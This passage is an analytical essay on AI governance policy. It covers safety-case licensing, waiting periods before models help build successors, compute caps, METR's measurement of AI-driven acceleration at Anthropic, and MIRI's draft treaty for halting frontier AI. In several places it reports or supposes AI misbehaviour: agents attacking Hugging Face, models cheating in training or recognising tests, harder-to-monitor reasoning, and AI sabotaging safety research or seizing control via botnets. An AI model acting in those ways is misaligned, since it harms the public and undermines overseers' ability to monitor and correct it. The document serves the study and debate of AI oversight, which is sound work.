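Containment might supply some of the missing evidence. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't use containment to cut the risk tenfold without becoming hopelessly uncompetitive, and about a 25% chance that it couldn't manage even a fourfold cut. Starting from 3%, a tenfold cut leaves a risk of about 0.31%, still slightly above his limit, and a fourfold cut leaves 0.77%. If his estimates are independent, a company has only about a 9% chance (15% × 60%) of getting both the favourable evidence and the tenfold cut. It would also need security good enough to keep the most capable states from stealing the model.

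Companies hope that AI systems will do much of the safety research before then. Greenblatt estimated, on assumptions he called quite optimistic, that this might add about six years' worth of work, five of them from systems that speed up research tenfold. But a developer would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging the research, which is nearly the same problem as proving that an AI system is safe. He thought companies had less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance case if they built expert-level AI within four years.

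These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has a track record to check them against. They predate the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, both of which have made the containment argument look weaker.

The table also shows how easily an authority could lower its standard. If it starts from a 20% risk, raising the acceptable limit from 0.25% to 5% cuts the required evidence ratio from 100 to 5. If it keeps the strict limit but accepts the applicant's claim that the starting risk was 3%, the ratio falls from 100 to 12. Nobody knows the true starting risk, so the authority could do this without admitting that it had lowered its standard. For the same reason, a cautious official could refuse almost any model by insisting on a high starting risk.

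### Whether strict licensing is a halt

The dilemma is weaker than it seems, because some models could honestly pass a strict test. A developer can show that a weak model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and the authority can license it without lowering its standard. A strict authority would refuse models too capable for that argument, but a much better way of understanding AI systems might one day let those pass as well.

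Licensing models only on proof of safety is close to what MIRI wants, except in where the halt begins. Since OpenAI already rates Astra at its highest level for hacking, a strict authority might refuse any new frontier model today. The two policies would then have almost the same effect on the models the authority covered. They would still differ in scope, because strict licensing in the United States alone would be a unilateral halt, and researchers could still look for better algorithms.

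The risk of a mistaken approval also grows with the number of decisions. Suppose an authority correctly refuses an unsafe model 95% of the time, and developers submit twenty unsafe models over several years. The chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A refused developer can revise its application and reapply, and one mistaken approval might be enough for a catastrophe. Someone would also have to decide when to end a halt, under much the same pressure and with the same immature science, but that decision would come up far less often. It would also concern whether anyone knows how to build such systems safely, rather than whether one company's product is good enough.

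Strict licensing could still attract people who would never support a halt. Optimists about alignment can accept a rule requiring proof of safety because they expect good models to meet it, while pessimists can accept it because they expect models to fail. The agreement would last until the authority refused its first important model. The optimists, and the company with billions of dollars invested in the model, would then have strong reason to argue that the standard was unreasonable. Pessimists who doubt licensing mostly doubt that it would survive this dispute.

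### Westover's objections

Westover examines a version of this policy that he calls safety-case-based pacing. A company that wants to deploy a model has to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns. He expects the auditors to give in, because they would have no principled method for judging a case, the documents would be complicated and controversial, and there would be strong pressure to continue. The companies would then carry on much as before, with the auditors' approval. Without clear standards, auditors could also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety.

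Westover's other main objection would hold even if auditors never made a mistake. He imagines a magic box that can show whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm, and argues that it would still be wrong to slow down only when the box gave a warning. Like Christiano, he worries about theft, which could spread the methods behind a powerful model even if the company never released or built it. He also thinks it is risky to stop only at the edge of danger, and compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

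A stop that comes late is also harder to coordinate. A company's promise to stop once AI becomes dangerous is hard to believe, whereas a company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now shows that it is serious. A future stop might come as a surprise and leave governments too little time to negotiate. Westover also worries that companies would avoid releasing their models, or running tests in which models might misbehave, so as not to give auditors a reason to stop them. The public would then know less about what AI systems can do.

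Some of these objections apply only to the version he describes. An authority that licensed training and checked a company's security before each large run would deal with much of the theft problem, though it would do little to stop the theft of algorithms that researchers discover between runs. His point about unprincipled judgements applies to every version, because auditors would lack a principled method whatever the licences covered.

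Westover also worries that safety cases could stop development for too long, allowing an adversary to build powerful AI first or delaying its benefits. Without clear standards, one authority might give way to pressure and approve everything while a more cautious one refused every application for years. He lists excessive delay as a minor issue, but it is still a reason to think carefully about strict licensing in one country, since he puts the American lead over China at only several months.

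The international ban he supports would hold back the adversary too, and his interim limits on AI research would not depend on anyone judging whether a model is safe. Greenblatt similarly objects to a company pausing alone, because a relatively responsible company that stopped would lose its chance to reduce the risk from less careful ones. He set aside the case in which governments made everyone stop, and noted that someone much more optimistic about regulation might reach different conclusions.

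### OpenAI's case for its own training runs

OpenAI moved towards safety cases on its own after the summer's incidents. In August it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

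The guidelines cover all three arguments to some degree, but mostly containment and trust. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat during training, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which training must stop. They should also attack their own sandboxes and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

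Senior managers, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Those in charge of a run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

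This puts the burden of proof where a licensing regime would, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and ordinary technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when someone prevents it. He thinks the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but that following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

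### Amodei's principles and the case for a fallible regulator

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and could check whether its safeguards worked as described. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei also wants waiting periods before new models may help to build their successors.

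These principles would not require companies to get a licence. A company could go ahead unless the government blocked it, so an unclear result would still favour the company. But the principles go further than the bill Anthropic pitched in October, because the government could act on an unacceptable risk without having to show that it was imminent. Amodei also wants a well-defined process for such decisions, so that they are not arbitrary or secretive. The US government has already intervened without a licensing law. CNA reports that in June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

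Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they have enough force. A company could mislead an authority with a risk report that met every formal requirement. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The choice of evaluator raises a similar problem. In June, Anthropic proposed that companies hire evaluators with no financial ties to them and that a rating and assignment system prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the October draft, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

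Lifland's view of the blocking power is probably the best short defence of licensing. He wants a pause as soon as possible, and he thinks contested judgements about which models to block are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving the government the power because, despite "many huge problems", it is "better than trusting the companies". Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt at Anthropic supports this comparison. Officials can be badly informed or give way to lobbying, but they do not usually lose a lot of money by refusing a licence.

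Supporters also expect the science to improve with use. A developer writing a safety case must state which evidence it lacks, and an authority that explained its refusals would tell researchers what to work on next. OpenAI expects its guidelines to change with experience. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company hopes international standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The prospect of improvement is a good reason to start requiring safety cases for models whose failures people can survive, but a much weaker reason to rely on them for a superintelligence.

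OpenAI's latest proposal would give an authority something easier to judge than whether a model is safe. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful. The first limit would depend on whether they could still reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Testers can measure that, at least roughly, without determining the model's aims. But Astra is already harder to monitor than its predecessor, so an authority that applied the limit strictly might soon have to refuse a licence.

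## Slowing development without stopping it

Under a slowdown, officials don't have to judge each model, which is what makes licensing hard. Most slowdowns proposed in 2026 target recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build better ones. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as Anthropic's have done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human involvement, and the successor builds the next one. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

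### Compute caps, waiting periods and delayed runs

A cap on research compute limits how much of their computing power AI companies can use for research rather than for serving customers. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies should use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep earning money from existing models, but would do far fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Their researchers could still think up better algorithms and make existing models cheaper to run. If the share for customers rose to 100%, no company could train a frontier model, and the cap would amount to a pause. The AI Futures Project proposes the cap as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

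Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects involve both. To avoid this problem, the proposal would make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used that compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

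A waiting period slows the feedback from one model to the next by barring a developer, for a fixed time after training a new model, from using it to improve future models. Meanwhile, researchers can keep working with older models, and the company can sell the new one. The AI Futures Project suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to increase it substantially. The wait also delays when a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own aims. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast should find the rule easy to accept, because it would do little to slow development if they are right. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do.

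A company can also delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from huge amounts of text. All its other research continues, including research on the methods that the delayed run will use.

### From the July letter to Amodei's 14 days

The word "pacing" spread with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to prepare for a slowdown but did not ask for one yet, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they turned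 to the government because companies in a race will slow down only together, which requires a way to check that everyone is keeping to the agreement.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they take these claims seriously enough to want the government to prepare now. They are less sure about slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly.

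On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

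He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they had done so, while training and technical progress continued. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the companies would use the time for better monitoring and containment, alignment research, interpretability and testing.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, which let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix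 more than 18,000 security issues.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country stopped together, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would, he and MIRI disagree largely about what governments can achieve. If he wouldn't, they disagree about alignment and how much would be lost by waiting.

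### How much time the measures buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would delay the arrival of an AI that fully automates AI research and of one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
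| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. All the figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, and the 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

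These delays are small mainly because research does not stop during a wait. Suppose each new model lets a company do research g times as fast as the previous one did, and that the company has to wait L days before using it. During the wait, the company works at 1/g of the speed it could have reached, so it loses

delay per generation = L × (1 − 1/g)

The table below adds this up over six generations of models. The calculation is rough, uses invented speed-ups, and assumes that each generation takes longer to build than the wait.

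| How much each new model speeds up research | Total delay with a 14-day wait | Total delay with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 14 days | 75 days |
| 1.5 times | 28 days | 150 days |
| 2 times | 42 days | 225 days |
| Research stops completely during each wait | 84 days | 450 days |

The last row shows the most that a wait can achieve, however fast self-improvement becomes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reached the same 84 days by assuming six generations and no progress during the waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver needed to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.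 Lifland's estimate is only about a third of Häggström's 84 days, but Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably, calling it "non-negligible" and useful practice.

Delaying a pretraining run achieves even less because it delays only one source of improvement. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and training existing models further, and the run benefits from what they have learned when it starts. But the 2 to 3 days do not include the security work that Anthropic did in the meantime. Christiano thinks good security has to come before a hard stop, so by his standards the 18,000 fixes may matter more than the delay.

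Compute caps have a different limitation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a company that loses half its training compute falls about four months behind (ln 2 ÷ ln 9 = 0.32 years) and then continues at its old pace. A cap that also leaves researchers short of compute for experiments would cause a longer delay, because algorithms would improve more slowly too. Even so, AI Futures Project finds that a cap at a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, and the group would much rather have that time later.

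### METR's findings at Anthropic

How much a few months matter depends partly on how much AI is already speeding up its own development. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

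METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the main measure, a score combining many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

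The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also said that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that results on easily checked tasks may overstate real improvement. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

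In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August assessment that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If the factor of two is right, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one year. A 60 to 90 day wait would add back about two months before AI research was fully automated. The most pessimistic readers doubt that much time is left. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not very confident in that conclusion.

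If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, as METR estimates, a company that could use no AI in its research would work at about 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice, and progress that now takes 12 months would take about 20. The AI Futures Project mentions such a ban as the extreme version of its proposal but considers a nine-month lag more sustainable. The 20-month figure is rough, since it relies on METR's least certain number and assumes that researchers would simply return to their old way of working. Still, the small gains in Lifland's estimates seem to come largely from choosing mild measures, and governments could slow development much more without stopping it.

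### What a few months are worth

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Lifland's estimates, the 60 to 90 day wait would provide 3.5 to 5 months of that extra time, and Anthropic's own 14 days about one month. Amodei wants other measures too, and the agency he proposes could lengthen the wait, but the measures quantified so far do not provide the year or two he asks for. Lifland thinks even that would be too little. He expects that bringing the risk very low will take many years, and that a slowdown this long would need an international agreement.

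Yudkowsky guesses that alignment may take thirty years or more, and five months is just over 1% of thirty years. MIRI expects that even a single project with no rivals and no deadline would probably end in everyone's death, so it sees little benefit in a slightly slower race. Someone can hold this view and still accept every number in Lifland's estimates.

The strongest argument that a few months matter a lot is that AI systems may soon do most alignment research. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate included AI systems that speed up safety research tenfold. At that rate, four months near the end would equal more than three years of research at today's pace. In the earlier model of risk and delay, with alignment research making good progress (τ = 5), four ordinary months cut a 90% risk to 84%, but four months of tenfold research cut it to about 46%. Anthropic's promise would help, since it bars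 a new model only from research meant to improve capabilities. For 14 days, the company's best model could work on alignment without speeding up its successor.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also puts much of his hope in automated alignment research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that even if AI systems do all the work, it still matters how much time they have. Before developers build each new generation, they need to know that it won't destroy humanity, and if they run out of time at any stage, they fail. Carlsmith writes that if opponents of any restraint admit that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, their plan for those scenarios is "to die".

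The pessimists have two good replies. One is Greenblatt's point that people would first have to show that the AI systems were not sabotaging the research. The waiting period partly addresses this by keeping the newest and most capable model from working on its successors for a while, but somebody still has to check the older model's work. The other follows from METR's caveat that it measured faster progress on well-specified tasks. Making a superintelligence safe is not such a task, since nobody can write a test that shows whether it has worked. AI may therefore speed up capability research much more than alignment research, in which case a few months near the end would bring far less alignment progress than the tenfold rate suggests.

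Lifland is also unconvinced. He calls the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous", and he had taken them into account when he concluded that the answer is more than a year or two away. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project nevertheless value late months of slowdown more than early ones, because the risk of going too fast is higher then and the available AI systems are more useful for alignment. They are confident that aggressive pacing should start by roughly the time companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing today. As with a threshold pause, waiting would risk a trigger that comes too late.

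As an illustration rather than a forecast, the group supposed that developing AI at full speed carried a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover, and that strict limits on each company's assessed risk could reduce this to about 40%. Such limits are a different policy from a waiting period, and Westover later argued against using them yet. Someone who counts the average number of lives saved would see an enormous gain, while someone who thinks a worldwide halt is possible would see a plan that still leaves a 40% chance of losing everything.

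### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's position is closer to the July letter than to MIRI's. He wants governments to be able to restrain AI development if the evidence shows they need to, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would already be showing considerable restraint, but that real attempts could do more harm than good. They might concentrate power in a few hands, give authoritarian states an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Like some participants in the 2023 debate, he worries that AI capabilities could jump when a restriction ends.

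He also thinks algorithms are much harder to control than chips. Governments can trace chips through a small number of suppliers, but research needs far less equipment and is harder to see. This could limit how long a restriction lasts, and Alexander made the same argument about a total stop. Research on algorithms continues during waiting periods and delayed runs, and a compute cap only slows it.

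Carlsmith separates "red-lighting", which means stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. Red-lighting is easier to organise internationally than a slowdown that requires countries to approve each other's models, because they may have to share algorithms and other secrets to do so. But he warns that if countries can't enforce a complete stop for long, they will soon need a way to do safety research and decide who may proceed.

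## What a halt would forbid and how it would end

To stop AI progress, governments would need a list of forbidden activities and a way to catch violators. Scher and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote such a list in November 2025, as part of a draft agreement with fifteen articles, and presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026. The draft would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would count chips, inspect data centres and define the forbidden research. The team admits that the political will to adopt the agreement does not exist yet.

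### Limits on training

The central rule limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute, which inspectors can measure by counting operations.

| Training compute | What the draft agreement would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned compute, uses only methods on an approved list, and waits for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
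| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train the model, unless the Technical Body makes an exception |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Nobody may do it |

The ceiling is deliberately low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute, and training GPT-4 took more than ten times as much. People could keep using models like these, so the best systems available would probably be old ones for years. There is a separate limit on further training because many existing models have published parameters, and nobody can recall them.

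Researchers could keep working on narrow applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots built for a specific task. The Technical Body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations from the ceiling.

### Finding the chips

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer with only that much hardware could not easily break the main rule.

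Inspectors would monitor the declared chips with cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic, and could rerun a developer's computations to check its account of them. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would let a data centre run existing models but make it hard to train new ones. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Chip factories would either accept monitoring or stop making AI chips.

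Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, so their limit of 16 is ambitious.

A country that suspected cheating could request a short-notice inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, so as drafted, the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which Scher and colleagues expect both countries to use anyway, and on whistleblowers, to whom the agreement promises asylum.

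If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop someone from building a superintelligence, a country could sabotage or seize the hardware, or destroy it by military force as a last resort. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

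### Building the off switch first

MIRI's team had proposed a less demanding first step six months earlier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) asked governments to build the kind of "off switch" that Bourgon described to Canadian parliamentarians, and to use it for a halt once they had the political will. Building the switch would not commit anyone to using it, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control might still want it as a defence against terrorism or the spread of dangerous models. The draft agreement could also come in stages, starting with joint declarations and information sharing between the two powers, then tests of verification methods, and finally binding limits.

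Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but they found no working prototypes of several more advanced tools, such as chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. Most of the halt plans they examined depend on at least one such tool. The draft agreement would at first rely on on-site inspectors instead. Its drafters think secure mechanisms inside the chips could take two to five years to develop.

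An off switch is also a conditional measure, because somebody has to decide when to use it. If governments waited for clear signs of danger, they would have the same problem as a company that promises to pause at a threshold. An off switch would still be better than company promises, since governments could stop everyone at once and would not have to devise inspections during an emergency.

### A threshold measured in compute

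Even a halt that started today would depend on numerical thresholds. MIRI's limits on training compute have some advantages over thresholds based on a model's abilities. A model cannot change how many operations its training took by recognising a test, and nobody has to uncover its hidden abilities. Inspectors can apply the limit before the model exists. The developer doesn't decide whether its own training run is allowed, and if the evidence is unclear, training does not go ahead.

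But training compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they chose cautious limits. They leave runs below 10²² FLOP alone because models of that size have so far seemed harmless, which is a judgement about what models can do. The Technical Body would also test the models it permitted and use the results to revise the limits.

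So the halt does rely on evaluations, but mostly to confirm that weak models are weak, which is the kind of finding evaluations support best. Testers could still be wrong, as they were about GPT-4 Turbo, and a new way of prompting an old model might reveal unexpected abilities.

Officials would also have to decide which research advances general AI and which merely applies it. That could be as hard as telling a safe model from an unsafe one, and companies would lobby over it. If evidence showed that the compute limits were too high, the head of the Technical Body could lower them at once, but only for thirty days. After that, the Council would have to approve the change, and either government could veto it.

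The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep running. In August 2025 its drafters thought these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They warned that once models could do so, governments would need to control the use of models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 suggest that this point may already have come. The agreement would forbid using a model for banned research, but an inspector would now have to find out what the model was working on, which is harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

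### Better algorithms under a halt

Better algorithms could make the limits ineffective even if everyone obeyed them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. A single invention can reduce it by more. According to the same research, the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold reduction, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

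The agreement would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including methods for training a model across many small, scattered clusters, as well as work on better AI chips. The Technical Body would let some of this research continue under monitoring and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research.

Suppose that, with today's methods, a dangerous model would need M times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and that methods improve by a factor of g each year. The ceiling then stops being safe after T years, where

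T = ln M / ln g

The values of M in the table are invented, since nobody knows the real one.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years until the ceiling is unsafe, if M = 100 | Years until the ceiling is unsafe, if M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (the 2024 estimate) | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 17 |
| 1.2 times | 25 | 38 |
| 1.1 times | 48 | 72 |

For the ceiling to hold for thirty years with M = 100, methods could improve by no more than about 17% a year, compared with the estimated 200%. A tenfold larger margin would add only about two years at the present pace, so the research ban matters far more than the exact compute limit.

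The Technical Body could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would cover ordinary computers. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. At a threefold improvement each year, one home computer could match what 16 H100s can do today within about three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

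The research ban is also hard to verify. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have on the order of 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. A large secret project would probably attract attention. But a few researchers with ordinary hardware could look for a completely different kind of AI, and the drafters accept that such a project would be much harder to notice. If it succeeded, the compute limits might not matter.

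Even an imperfect ban could slow progress a great deal, however. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and many experiments need large clusters. Barnett and Scher add that ideas may become harder to find. Waiting periods and delayed training runs leave algorithmic research legal, so a halt would probably slow it more, even if some researchers evaded the ban.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis also considered a simpler halt, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rivals could verify it fairly easily, because advanced chips come from only a few dozen large and fragile factories. They thought it might delay dangerous AI by decades even without a research ban, but only if it started soon enough. In 2025 they cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Each year of waiting would leave developers with more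 chips on which to run better algorithms.

### Who could say that the halt may end

The fifteen articles set no conditions for ending the halt. The agreement has no expiry date, and the Council would have to agree on any fundamental change, so the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force by refusing. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in the accompanying report. These might include a record of several years in which alignment researchers solve problems in their field, an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

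Barnett and Scher ask for "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. They expect this to take years or decades to reach, and want the halt to last centuries if necessary. They concede that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the argument for a halt. Because the halt would prevent stronger systems, researchers would build up their record on systems too weak to overpower anyone, and the pessimists' third premise is that success on weak systems does not carry over to stronger ones. A consensus raises the same difficulty, since experts might agree because they understood how to make a superintelligence safe, or merely because thirty years of work on weaker systems had gone well. Politicians in Washington and Beijing would have to tell which, with advice from experts who might be eager to resume.

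The pessimists' strongest evidence is about behavioural tests of opaque systems, so the Council would need another kind of evidence. It could ask researchers to predict what aims a new training method would produce, then check the predictions by looking inside the resulting models. Rival teams could build models with secret aims and challenge the researchers to find those aims. If the researchers succeeded with all of 300 such models, the formula used earlier for tests without a failure would give an upper limit of about 1% on their miss rate.

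That would be far better evidence than anyone has now, but it would cover only the kinds of concealment that the rival teams knew how to build. A superintelligence might hide its aims in a way no one had thought of, so the Council would also need a theory explaining why the method kept working as systems grew more capable. No one has such a theory or has shown that one is impossible.

### Possible ways out

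Researchers might find a way of building AI that people can understand from the start. This would be the most direct answer to opacity, since nobody would need to decipher a trained network, and Barnett and Scher mention other approaches to AI with better safety properties. But the halt might obstruct this search, because the draft lets the Technical Body restrict any approach that seems likely to lead to superintelligence, including those that would make a halt unnecessary. A new approach might also need far less compute, so publishing it could undermine the compute limits before anyone had shown that it was safe. The Technical Body could let selected teams do this work under monitoring, but it would have to choose them well.

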